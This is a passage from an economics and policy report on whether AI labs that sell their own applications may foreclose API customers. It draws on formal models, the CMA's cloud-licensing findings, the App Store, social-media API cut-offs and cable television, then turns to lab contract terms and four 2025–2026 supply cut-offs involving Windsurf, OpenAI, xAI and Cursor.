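Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, studied a case in which integration can help users. Their model has one AI provider, one application firm and, in a second period, a new provider with an equally capable AI model. The application firm spends money adapting the AI model to its product. Better adaptation attracts more use, and the firm pays the provider a fee for each unit of use. The fee reduces the firm's return on adaptation, so it spends less on adaptation than it would if the AI model were free.

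Two things affect whether the firm switches models in the second period. Its experience with the original model makes that model cheaper to keep adapting, and k measures the strength of this effect. Anything the original provider has published, such as model weights, documentation or tools, makes the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt. The firm stays with the original model if its experience lowers the cost of adapting at least as much as the published material does.

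If the original provider and the application firm merge, the fee between them disappears, and the firm invests more in adaptation and learns more from it. But Xu and colleagues assume that the merged company has to keep using its own model, so it cannot use the newcomer's model even when that one would be cheaper to adapt.

Which effect wins depends on k. The values in the authors' main example give these results, in arbitrary units:

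| | Combined profit of provider and application firm | Benefit to users | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 43 | 104 | 154 |
| Merged, k = 0.10 | 41 | 71 | 112 |
| Merged, k = 0.15 | 46 | 93 | 139 |
| Merged, k = 0.18 | 49 | 108 | 157 |

The total for separate companies includes 7 for the newcomer, which gets no business after a merger. The two companies profit from merging when k is above about 0.124, but the merger benefits users only above 0.172 and society as a whole only above 0.176. Between 0.124 and 0.176, the companies would want a merger that leaves society worse off. When k is above 0.192, the application firm would have stayed with the original provider anyway, so the merger removes the fee without depriving anyone of a better option.

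Much of this harm comes from the assumption that the merged company can't use the newcomer's model. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues let it use that model for part of its operations. If it could choose freely for all its operations, it would pick the newcomer's model whenever k was below about 0.164 in this example, because that would be more profitable. The merger would then do overall harm only when k was between about 0.164 and 0.176. A merger review should therefore ask whether the merged company would stop buying from other labs.

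The model describes how a provider could shut out a rival AI model, not a rival application, because it includes only one application firm. It fits SpaceX's purchase of Cursor better than Anthropic's launch of Claude Code. It also assumes that the application firm maximizes its profit one period at a time and ignores the lock-in it is building up. A firm that looked further ahead might spread its work across several AI models from the start.

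Lock-in also looks less one-sided here than in Besanson's model. When k is above about 0.237 in the example, the original provider charges a low fee from the start, because early use builds experience that makes the application firm less likely to switch. The low fee gives the firm some compensation in advance for later lock-in.

### The natural-monopoly argument

Besanson's model has a single provider, which was a realistic worry in 2023. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve the market more cheaply than several, because training a model is expensive but answering one more request costs little. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Spread across users, $100 million is $100 each for a million users and $1 each for 100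 million, so the largest company has the lowest costs.

One model can also serve many industries, which spreads the cost further. The leading companies already had computing power, skilled researchers and private data, all of which were scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected a few companies to dominate the frontier while many others competed with weaker models.

They also warned that a provider might enter its customers' markets and then cut off their access. They saw early signs of favouritism, since OpenAI had let selected partners, including the payments company Stripe, build on GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested in Stripe. He had promised that OpenAI wouldn't compete with its customers, but the blog that published the remark later removed it at OpenAI's request.

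The frontier is still concentrated, and the labs have entered their customers' markets, but no monopoly has emerged. OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023. In the figures Besanson uses, Anthropic's share of business API usage has since risen from about 12% to 32%, ahead of OpenAI's 25% and Google's 20%. Open-weight models have also closed much of the gap. Xu and colleagues note that independent tests placed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, near GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though the best closed models kept an advantage on some tasks.

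One likely reason is that demand grew enough to support several labs. By early 2026, annualized revenue was about $25 billion at OpenAI and $30 billion at Anthropic. Models also go out of date quickly, so even the leader has to keep paying for training, and competitors get repeated chances to overtake it. The cost argument could still prove right if training costs outgrow revenue and some labs drop out. Application firms would then have much less bargaining power.

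### Predictions that researchers could test

In the models of Besanson and of Xu and colleagues, the danger to an application firm depends on how easily it can replace its AI model, although lock-in can make a merger better for users if those users would have stayed with the same AI model anyway. Neither includes several labs that each own an application, so they can't show whether competition between such labs would protect application firms.

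Researchers could test Besanson's main prediction by sending identical requests through a provider's own application and its API, at the same times of day for several months, and comparing speed, error rates and usable context length. The provider's application adds its own instructions, caching and tools, so a difference wouldn't prove discrimination, but a large and lasting one would be hard to attribute to those additions alone.

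The lock-in version predicts that the gap widens as customers become more dependent. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos and other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson draws no conclusion from the episode, which an ordinary shortage of computing power could also explain. Comparing API customers that compete with Anthropic to similar customers that don't would help, because a shortage should slow both groups, while foreclosure should slow only the competitors.

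Researchers could also measure lock-in directly. Xu and colleagues suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of experience with one provider's model, then recording how much work it takes them to adapt that model and a competitor's to new tasks. If the experience saves almost as much work on the competitor's model as on the original, lock-in is weak and a provider that mistreats its customers can expect to lose them.

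## What cloud, app-store and other cases show

AI labs have competed with their own customers for only a few years. Microsoft, Apple and Facebook have done it for much longer, and regulators and courts have read some of their internal documents. Economists have also measured what happened to prices and products in a few older markets where a supplier owned one of the competing firms.

### Microsoft's licences on rival clouds

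Microsoft's cloud, Azure, competes with Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud. Many businesses have programs that need Windows Server, Microsoft's server operating system, so Amazon and Google have to buy licences from Microsoft to host them. Microsoft is therefore both their supplier and their rival, as Anthropic is to Cursor.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that AWS and Google can pay Microsoft more for some software than Azure's own customers do. A business that already owns Windows Server licences can also use them on Azure at no extra charge through the Azure Hybrid Benefit scheme, but it has to pay for the software again on AWS or Google Cloud.

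Microsoft has no internal price for Windows Server, so the CMA could not compare what Azure pays with what its rivals pay. It instead took the records of Azure's British customers for 2024 and calculated what their Windows Server licences would have cost at the price Microsoft charges AWS. The CMA's *Appendix T* gives the results as a share of what the customers paid Azure:

| Customer's yearly spending on Azure | Licence cost as a share of the whole bill | Licence cost as a share of the bill for Windows machines |
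|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $1 million | 10–20% | 60–70% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 5–10% | 50–60% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 5–10% | 50–60% |
| $10 million to $20 million | 5–10% | 60–70% |
| Over $20 million | 5–10% | 70–80% |

To match a $100 Azure price for Windows machines, AWS would have to spend $50 to $80 on licences, leaving $20 to $50 for hardware, electricity and staff. If the customer is choosing a cloud for everything it runs, licences take only $5 to $20 of each $100, and AWS can make up the loss elsewhere. The CMA thought most customers fall somewhere in between. A coding tool sold on its own is like the Windows machines, because model fees can take up most of its price. An AI feature inside a large software package is more like the customer's whole cloud bill.

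The CMA blacked out the price gaps to protect commercial secrets. The 1,000% figure in the appendix is an assumption in a worked example. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes AWS's and Google's prices as "much higher" than those of Azure customers, but gives no number.

The evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of different prices. Customers use Windows Server much more on Azure than on AWS or Google Cloud, and the CMA attributed this "at least partly" to the licences. Some customers would probably have chosen Azure anyway because they already used other Microsoft products. The CMA also estimated AWS's and Google's profit margins on services that include Microsoft software. It said the margins were consistent with partial foreclosure but did not prove it. Microsoft replied that Amazon and Google can compete profitably for this business and that the CMA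 had no representative evidence of harm to customers. The CMA did not publish an estimate of how many customers chose Azure because of the licences, which is needed to calculate Microsoft's incentive to foreclose rivals.

In a British lawsuit against Microsoft, Maria Luisa Stasi is claiming more than £1.7 billion for about 59,000 organisations, or roughly £29,000 each, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Maria Luisa Stasi v Microsoft Corporation* (2026). Her economist, Abraham Wickelgren, argues that customers can lose even if no rival leaves the market. In his account, AWS and Google earn less on customers who need Windows, so they focus on customers who use Linux, a free alternative. This weaker competition lets Microsoft charge Windows customers more for cloud services. An application firm could respond similarly to a more expensive model by giving up on the heavy users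 it loses money on.

Microsoft's economist, Fiona Scott Morton, objected that the price a company charges itself is meaningless, so a gap between that price and a rival's proves nothing. She wanted Wickelgren to test for a margin squeeze instead. The two also disagreed about what would happen if Microsoft had to treat everyone alike. Wickelgren first assumed that AWS's price would fall to Azure's level, but later accepted that Azure's price might rise, which is the risk Rey and Tirole saw in non-discrimination rules. In April 2026, the Competition Appeal Tribunal let the claim go ahead without deciding who was right, and criticised both experts for being partisan.

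Nothing has yet forced Microsoft to change its licences. In March 2026 Microsoft and Amazon agreed to lower the fees customers pay to move data between clouds, but the CMA saw no material progress on licensing. The CMA opened a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software in May. In October, its *Proposed decision* (2026) proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to impose rules on how Microsoft treats rivals. The final decision is due by February 13, 2027, and EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists cloud licensing among the subjects the CMA may take up afterwards. Stasi's claim covers conduct since December 2018. If she is right, the practice will have lasted more than eight years by the time a regulator can act on it, far longer than any AI model has stayed on the market.

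Microsoft's method resembles what an AI lab could do with its API and subscription prices. The main difference is how much customers depend on the input. The CMA found that customers are unable or unwilling to give up Microsoft's software, and fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year. A program written for Windows often can't run on anything else, while most instructions written for Claude will at least work on a competing model.

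### Cloud companies and their AI partners

The labs are dependent customers too, because they rent computing from cloud companies that also build AI models. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three such relationships in a January 2025 report: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion, and the labs had promised to spend much of that money on their investors' clouds.

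The partners got computing that other developers struggled to find. Some of their discounts were much larger than the advertised ones, although FTC staff did not compare them with the discounts other large customers negotiate in private. Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use. Some other AI developers waited months for servers with the right chips, and one start-up lost priority for chips to a cloud company's partner. This is a single case, and a supplier without enough chips has to put somebody last, but it shows how a supplier can hurt a customer without raising a price or ending a contract.

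One cloud company noted in an internal document that it could resell the computers it had built for its AI partner, or use them itself, if the partner ran out of money. Similarly, cutting off an application firm costs an AI lab less during a chip shortage, because the lab can more easily sell the freed computing capacity to other customers or use it itself.

At least one of the partnerships also included a protection that application firms would like: the AI developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those on its own API. The developer couldn't release a new model on its own API first, or keep a substantially better one for its own customers. One cloud company had asked for equal timing, features and prices. So a contract can include a promise of equal treatment, though the FTC report does not establish how well it worked. Cloud companies could demand it because they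 had billions of dollars and the chips the labs needed, which a start-up buying tokens does not have.

### Apple's App Store

Apple takes a commission of up to 30% when iPhone users pay for digital goods or subscriptions inside an app. The rate is 15% for small developers and for subscriptions after the first year. Until courts and regulators intervened, Apple also banned apps from telling users they could pay less elsewhere, a practice lawyers call anti-steering.

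Spotify competes with Apple Music, which pays Apple no commission. In 2014 Spotify began charging iPhone users €12.99 for a subscription that cost €9.99 on its website, and two years later it stopped selling subscriptions in the app. In March 2024 the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion for stopping music services from telling iPhone users about cheaper offers, and concluded that many of those users may have paid too much as a result. Spotify still stayed larger than Apple Music throughout, mainly because users could subscribe on the web. An application firm that can buy from a second lab has a better way around its supplier, since Spotify's iPhone users had to find the website on their own.

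Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, challenged Apple's commission in August 2020 by offering its in-game currency for $7.99 if players paid Epic directly and $9.99 if they paid through Apple. Apple removed the game the same day. In 2021 a federal judge in California rejected most of Epic's claims but ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways of paying. Apple complied in January 2024 by allowing links but charged 27% on purchases made through them. Developers also had to cover the cost of processing those payments, so they saved almost nothing. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

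In April 2025 the judge found Apple in contempt of court and banned any commission on those purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but ruled that a total ban went too far, and told the judge to consider what fee would be fair. Epic had won the right to direct users elsewhere, but for years that right was of little use because the court had not limited what Apple could charge. A neutrality rule for AI models could fail for the same reason if it guaranteed access without limiting the price.

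Lower app-store commissions have mostly not led to lower prices. The EU's Digital Markets Act forced Apple to offer developers new terms in 2024, and the consultancy Analysis Group found that developers kept or raised their prices on more than 90% of the products it studied, although their commissions had fallen by about ten percentage points. Apple paid for the study, which covered only the first few months, but the result is what economic theory would predict for many apps. Suppose a game company can sell 1,000 copies of an item at $10 or 1,080 copies at $9, and an extra copy costs nothing to make. If Apple takes 30%, the company keeps $7,000 at the higher price and $6,804 at the lower one. If Apple takes 15%, it keeps $8,500 or $8,262. The higher price earns more in both cases, so the lower commission gives the company no reason to cut its price.

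Per-token charges affect application prices differently from App Store commissions. Each extra user of an AI application adds to the firm's model bill, so the firm earns more by raising its price when tokens get more expensive and lowering it when they get cheaper. The App Store evidence therefore probably understates how much users of AI applications would gain from cheaper API access or lose from more expensive access.

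### Facebook, Twitter and Reddit

Social networks have used their APIs against rivals more openly than Microsoft or Apple have. In January 2013 Twitter released Vine, a short-video app that let people find their Facebook friends through Facebook's API. That day, a Facebook executive proposed shutting off Vine's access, and Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." Until December 2018, Facebook's rules for developers also banned apps that copied its main features.

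Twitter closed Vine four years later, but nobody has worked out how much the lost access contributed. Vine also faced competition from Instagram video and lost popular performers to sites that paid them. No court made Facebook restore access. The FTC included the API policy in its 2020 monopoly lawsuit, but the judge dismissed that part of the case, partly because the cut-offs had happened years earlier.

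Facebook's API was free, so Facebook lost no API revenue when it cut off Vine, and even a tiny benefit would have made the decision worthwhile. An AI lab that cut off a large customer would lose the profit from that customer's API use.

Twitter banned independent apps for reading tweets, such as Tweetbot, in January 2023, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. The apps showed users no Twitter adverts, so they were costing the company money. Twitter then ended most free access to its API. It charged $100 a month for a basic plan that let customers read 10,000 tweets, and large customers reportedly had to pay at least $42,000 a month. Most of the other people affected were not rivals. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, academics reported more than 100 studies cancelled, paused or moved to another platform.

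Reddit's price rise the same year resembles AI pricing more closely because Reddit charged by use. It set a price of $12,000 for 50 million API requests, which its own app did not have to pay. Apollo, an independent app for reading Reddit, was making 7 billion requests a month, so it would have owed about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year.

This came to about $2.50 a month per Apollo user, which many might have paid. But Apollo's developer, Christian Selig, had already sold yearly subscriptions at a lower price, and Reddit gave him about a month before the charges began. He closed the app on June 30, 2023. A longer notice period might have helped him as much as a lower price. AI application firms are in a similar position when they sell yearly plans and their supplier can change token prices within weeks.

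Reddit had a second reason to charge, because AI companies were using its API to collect training data for free. Labs can also have more than one motive for a price rise, which is one reason it is hard to tell from a price alone whether a supplier meant to harm a rival.

### What economists have measured

In most of these cases, nobody knows what would have happened if the supplier had behaved differently. Economists have tried to estimate this in other markets.

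The most detailed study concerns American cable television. *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2018) examines regional sports channels, which show local teams' games. Some cable companies own these channels and also supply them to competing cable and satellite companies. The study uses data from 2000 to 2010 on prices, viewing and which companies carried which channels to estimate what viewers would pay for each channel and how channels bargain over fees with cable and satellite companies. It then simulates what would happen if one of these companies bought or sold a channel.

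The study found both effects that theory predicts. A cable company that owned a channel took account of about 79 cents of each dollar its decisions earned or cost the channel, which removed most of the double markup. It also considered what it could gain by denying the channel to competitors. Where US rules forced owners to sell to competitors on fair terms, buying a channel lowered the average cable price by about 1.2%, or 67 cents a month, and about 9% more households got the channel. Without the rules, the average gains were smaller and varied more from channel to channel, because some owners would withhold the channel or charge competitors more for it.

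The rules had a gap because they covered only channels that reached distributors by satellite. In Philadelphia and San Diego, where sports channels travelled over land lines, the cable companies that owned the channels kept them from satellite competitors for years. This is some of the best evidence that a supplier will shut out rivals when it can, and that integration and a duty to supply can work well together. The evidence is harder to apply to AI, because fans of a team have no substitute for the channel that shows its games. A regulator can also tell whether a satellite company carries a channel, but would struggle to tell whether a lab is giving a rival slightly slower answers.

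Justine Hastings and Richard Gilbert (2005) studied wholesale petrol, an input that is much easier to replace. In 1997 the oil refiner Tosco bought the West Coast refineries and petrol stations of its competitor Unocal, which put Tosco's stations into closer competition with independent stations in some cities than in others. Hastings and Gilbert compared wholesale prices across cities before and after the purchase, and found that Tosco charged more for unbranded petrol where its own stations competed more with the independents that bought it. So a supplier can raise rivals' costs even when several firms sell the same commodity, if those firms have little spare capacity or also own competing stations. The market for AI models may come to look similar. But independent stations can only buy from refineries close enough to supply them, while an application firm can buy tokens from anywhere.

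Zhu and Liu (2018), in *Competing with Complementors*, studied what happens when a platform starts selling the same products as the businesses that rely on it. They recorded 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon. Ten months later, Amazon had begun to sell 4,852 of them, about 3%. It tended to pick popular products with good reviews and to avoid those that took a lot of work to sell.

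Zhu and Liu then compared these products with similar ones that Amazon had left alone. Shoppers benefited from cheaper delivery, and sales rose. Small sellers who now faced Amazon were more likely to stop offering the product and less likely to expand their range. The study can't show whether Amazon used its sellers' private data to choose products, and an ordinary retailer entering the market might also have discouraged sellers. The launches of Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business look similar, since application firms had already shown that those markets were valuable. But Amazon did not control its sellers' product costs, whereas a lab sets the price of the tokens it sells to a rival.

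Two studies of phone apps reached different results on how innovation changes when a platform owner enters an app category. Wen and Zhu (2019) found that when Google seemed likely to enter a category on its Android phones, developers updated the threatened apps about 5% less, raised their prices by about 2%, and moved their effort to new apps and to categories Google was not entering. Foerderer and colleagues (2018) found that after Google released Google Photos in 2015, competing photo apps became about 10% more likely to issue a major update. One explanation is that Google's app brought more attention to photo apps, which made improving them more worthwhile. Claude Code may have drawn similar attention to coding tools, so the growth of competing tools is poor evidence that Anthropic treats them fairly.

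### One gateway or several suppliers

Most of the rivals in these cases needed something that only one company could give them, and several of the suppliers gave up little or no income by withholding it:

| Case | What the rival needed | Another source of it | What the supplier lost by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server | Licences for customers' existing programs | None for programs that need Windows | Licence fees from rival clouds |
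| App Store | Access to iPhone users inside an app | The web, with no link to it | Commission on the app's sales |
| Facebook and Vine | Users' lists of friends | None | Nothing |
| Reddit and Apollo | Reddit's posts | None | Nothing until 2023 |
| Sports channels | Games of the local team | None | Fees from rivals' subscribers |
| AI models | Answers good enough for the task | Other labs and open-weight models | API profit, unless others buy the capacity |

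Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) compare AI competition with the browser wars of the 1990s in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*. Three-quarters of internet users had adopted Netscape's browser within four months of its release. Microsoft responded by including Internet Explorer free with Windows and restricting how Netscape could be distributed, and Netscape's business collapsed. Chan et al. point out that people used one browser but often use several AI products, which makes it less likely that one company will take the whole market. They think business customers are more tied to their suppliers because they build tools and training around a particular model.

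Giving a product away is also more expensive in AI. An extra copy of a browser cost Microsoft almost nothing, but every answer from a model uses computing power. A lab that squeezes rivals with a cheap subscription therefore pays more as the subscription grows. Google could bear this cost longer than Anthropic or OpenAI because it makes its own chips, runs its own cloud and has other large businesses.

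Having several suppliers protects an application firm only if more than one is good enough at any given time. Ramzanali and Rajan worry about a "serial monopoly", in which one lab after another has the best model and exploits its customers for a few months. The lead has changed hands, as when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan fear that a temporary leader could gain lasting control of applications, but none of the cases here tests that. Apple and Microsoft kept their positions for decades, so their customers could not simply wait for a better supplier.

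The other big difference is that labs run short of computing. Microsoft can sell another Windows licence without taking one away from Azure, but a lab with no spare chips has to choose whom to serve. In the earlier example, a provider made $10 a month from each of a rival's users and $30 from each user of its own application. If both used the same amount of computing and new customers were waiting for the provider's application, it would earn $20 more a month for each of the rival's users it replaced with a new customer, even if none of the rival's users switched. But a subscriber who uses Claude Code all day for a flat fee may bring in much less per chip than Cursor, which pays for every token. A shortage would then give Anthropic a reason to ration its own subscribers first.

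## Contract terms and the supply cut-offs of 2025 and 2026

A lab that wants to drop a customer has to do so within the terms of their contract. Large buyers negotiate their own contracts and keep them private, while everyone else accepts the standard terms on the lab's website. An application firm's position under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* is quite different from its position under the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025, even though the two companies charge almost the same per token.

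### What customers may not build

OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' answers to develop AI models that compete with its products and services, with two exceptions. Customers may train a model that sorts or classifies data, as long as they don't sell or distribute it, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI. Google's Gemini API terms also forbid customers to develop competing models with the service. Neither rule covers competing applications, so a firm can run a coding tool on GPT-6.2 Astra and take customers from Codex without breaking OpenAI's rule, provided it doesn't train a rival model on the answers.

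Anthropic's ban on using its services to "build a competing product or service" is wider. Anthropic gives training competing AI models and reselling the service as examples, but doesn't specify what the product has to compete with, so the ban can be read narrowly or broadly.

On a narrow reading, Anthropic's rule on competing products covers only those that compete with the Claude models or the API. A customer may not train a rival model on Claude's answers or resell access without approval, but may sell a coding tool or a legal assistant. On a broad reading, the rule covers any product that competes with anything Anthropic sells. Cursor would then have been in breach since Anthropic launched Claude Code, and a legal software firm could have been in breach as soon as Anthropic released Claude for Legal.

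Anthropic's two examples favour the narrow reading, since both concern the model itself. The terms also let customers use Claude in products they sell, and that permission would be much less useful if it excluded every market Anthropic enters. The best evidence is that Anthropic has kept selling Claude to coding tools that compete with its own.

Other clauses in Anthropic's contract support the broad reading of the rule. Customers agree that words such as "including" are "not limiting", so the examples don't narrow the rule. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but Anthropic's customers agree that neither side counts as the drafter. They also agree that Anthropic keeps its rights even if it doesn't use them, so its past tolerance of coding tools would not stop it from enforcing the rule later. A public ruling on the question is unlikely because Anthropic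 and OpenAI both send disputes to private arbitration.

The word "build" is ambiguous too. It can mean running a product on Claude, as Cursor does, or using Claude to write the code of a product that runs on something else. Anthropic's known enforcement against other labs has concerned the second kind of use.

### How quickly supply can end

The standard terms also settle how much warning a customer gets and what it can recover afterwards:

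| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract without a reason | At any time, with 30 days' notice | Not during the agreed term, but either side can decline to renew with 30 days' notice |
| Ending it for a serious breach | 30 days' notice, unless the customer fixes the breach | 30 days' notice, unless the customer fixes the breach |
| Suspending a customer who breaks the rules | Immediately, on a reasonable belief | Immediately if necessary |
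| Raising list prices | After 30 days | After 14 days |
| Most a customer can recover | The last 12 months' fees, but no lost profits, and nothing for a suspension | The last 12 months' fees, but no lost profits, unless OpenAI acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

Anthropic's ban on competing products matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic can end a contract without giving a reason. A firm that wins a dispute over the ban's meaning can still lose access a month later. The ban does let Anthropic act faster, since it can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's own users, is breaking the rule. Anthropic can also suspend a customer if continuing to serve it would materially raise Anthropic's costs.

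Thirty days' notice is about what Reddit gave the developer of Apollo, who closed his app. It is also shorter than the 45 days for which Anthropic and a customer must try to settle a dispute informally before either can start arbitration. Supply could therefore end before an arbitrator took the case, unless the customer obtained a court order to continue it in the meantime.

OpenAI's standard agreement gives customers more protection than Anthropic's, but only until the term ends. A firm that has bought a year's service can count on most of that year, but one that renews monthly is hardly safer than an Anthropic customer.

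Neither company's standard terms include a change-of-control clause, which lets one side end the contract if a new owner takes over the other. Both restrict assignment (transferring the contract to another company), but a firm usually remains the party to its contracts when a buyer acquires its shares. Anthropic hardly needs a change-of-control clause because it can end the contract with a month's notice. But since September 2025 it has refused to serve companies that are more than half-owned by companies based in places it doesn't serve, such as China.

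Anthropic promises not to train models on what its business customers send and receive, and OpenAI promises not to use that material to improve its services unless the customer agrees. A lab therefore can't openly train on an application firm's best prompts, but it can see from billing records which customers' token use is growing fastest. Neither promise clearly stops it from using that information to choose its next product.

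### Four cut-offs and three explanations

Four cut-offs between June 2025 and August 2026 became public:

| | Windsurf | OpenAI | xAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Date | June 2025 | Around August 1, 2025 | January 2026 | Notice on August 28, 2026 |
| Notice | Under five days | None reported | None reported | 76 days |
| Reason given | Too little computing capacity, and priority for lasting customers | Breach of Anthropic's terms | A policy towards major competitors, according to Cursor | Distrust of the new owner |
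| Rivalry | Coding tool that OpenAI was about to buy | Rival lab | Rival lab, using Claude through Cursor | Coding tool that the owner of a rival lab had bought |
| Alternatives | Claude from other suppliers, Gemini, users' own API keys | Its own models | Its own models and other labs' | Claude, Gemini, Grok, users' own API keys |
| Outcome | Supply resumed in July 2025 under another buyer | Access for benchmarking and safety tests only | xAI's parent company later bought Cursor | Cut-off never took effect; new agreement on December 2, 2026 |

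If a lab cuts off a customer to avoid supplying a rival lab, the cut-off should follow a tie between the customer and the rival, and supply should resume when the tie ends. If the lab is protecting its own application, we would expect it to cut off the strongest competing applications, whoever owns them. If it is worried about copying or misuse, there should be some sign that the customer would do either, and better safeguards should be enough to restore supply.

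### Windsurf

Windsurf made a code editor much like Cursor. In May 2025 news reports said that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 later that month, it did not supply the new models to Windsurf directly, so Windsurf's users could use them only with their own API keys. On June 3 Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, announced that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice.

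Anthropic reduced the amount of Claude that Windsurf could buy but did not end the contract, and a notice period for termination gives little protection against a reduction. Anthropic's current standard terms provide the service only "as available".

Anthropic said it was giving priority to customers who would stay. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that week that Anthropic was short of computing power, and that it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The shortage explains why Anthropic had to reduce some customer's supply, and OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf explains why it chose Windsurf. A customer that will soon belong to a rival lab brings in little future revenue, and during a shortage Anthropic could sell the same capacity to others.

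Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other suppliers, cut the price of using Google's Gemini in its editor and removed Claude from its free plan. In July OpenAI's purchase collapsed, reportedly over Microsoft's right to see Windsurf's technology. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues and paid about $2.4 billion, mostly for a licence to the technology. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. About six weeks after Mohan's complaint, Cognition announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again.

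Windsurf competed with Claude Code before, during and after the six-week cut-off, and its new owner also sold a competing coding agent. The main change by the time supply resumed was that OpenAI was no longer the buyer. Windsurf is therefore the clearest case of a lab refusing to supply another lab, but a poor example of a lab protecting its own application. The shortage may also have eased by July, which would have made it easier for Anthropic to resume supply.

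Anthropic may have acted partly out of fear of copying. If OpenAI had owned the editor, it could have seen Claude's answers and how it handled large amounts of real programming work. Anthropic did not give this as a reason.

### OpenAI's own use of Claude

OpenAI was an ordinary API customer of Anthropic until the summer of 2025, when Anthropic cut off its access. OpenAI's staff had connected Claude to internal tools to compare it with their own models on coding, writing and safety. When the news became public on August 1, Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, which violated its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is standard practice, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests.

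OpenAI sold no product that ran on Claude, so no application's users lost access to a model through Anthropic's cut-off. The most Anthropic could gain was to deprive a rival's programmers of a tool they liked, and OpenAI had its own coding agent, Codex. The cut-off probably did little to harm competition or protect Claude Code.

The case is mainly a refusal to supply a rival lab, with the contract as the justification, but it also shows why the contract's wording matters. Anthropic's ban covers using Claude to build a competing product, so it arguably applies to a programmer who writes part of GPT-5's training software with Claude Code, even if none of Claude's output enters the training data. OpenAI's ban covers only the use of its models' output to develop rival models, so an Anthropic engineer who used Codex to fix a billing system would probably be within OpenAI's rules.

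### xAI's engineers in Cursor

In January 2026 Claude stopped responding in Cursor for staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told colleagues that Cursor had said Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. He expected the loss to hurt productivity but also to push xAI to develop its own coding products. In the same week Anthropic stopped outside coding tools from running on flat-rate Claude subscriptions, a separate pricing issue.

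xAI was Cursor's customer in this arrangement, and Cursor was Anthropic's. Anthropic's terms cover both relationships. A customer may not support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product with Claude, and Anthropic can suspend the customer because of what one of its users does. An application firm that depends on Claude may therefore have to turn away business on Anthropic's behalf.

Cursor probably lost little, since xAI was one customer among many. A broad reading of "competing product" would make the duty much heavier. Many companies that use Cursor write legal, financial or small-business software, and Anthropic now sells products in all three areas. If Anthropic asked Cursor to block those companies from Claude, they would have good reason to switch to a tool that runs on other models. There is no sign that Anthropic has asked for this, and according to Wu, the policy was aimed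 at major competitors.

xAI was badly placed to complain, because its own enterprise terms have banned customers from using its services to help develop any similar or competing product. As in the OpenAI case, the cut-off fits the refusal to supply a rival lab better than it fits the other explanations. Anthropic left Cursor's other customers alone, which it would not have done if it had wanted to weaken Cursor.

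SpaceX absorbed xAI in February and reached a tentative deal with Cursor in late April. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. SpaceX would probably have wanted one anyway, but Wu's reaction shows that a refusal can speed up a rival's plans to do without the supplier. The earlier calculation of lost API profit and regained users leaves out this effect.

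### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 and would not give it any future models, starting with the upcoming Astra.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and cited earlier conduct by Musk's companies. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. The violation was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. OpenAI added that more capable models gave it a greater responsibility to check how customers used them, and linked to a page about Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

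The worry about distillation was concrete because the models' answers pass through Cursor, whose new owner was training a competing model. SpaceX said in June that it had been training one jointly with Cursor for months. The two companies released Grok 4.5 in July and offered it on every Cursor plan, as Constantin noted in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Training Grok on OpenAI's answers would break even OpenAI's narrow rule.

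OpenAI's custom contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. November 12 was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, which suggests a 90-day window, although neither side has published the contract. If so, OpenAI could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved, because it had to cancel within the window or accept the new owner for the rest of the contract. Giving notice preserved its right to cancel while the companies talked.

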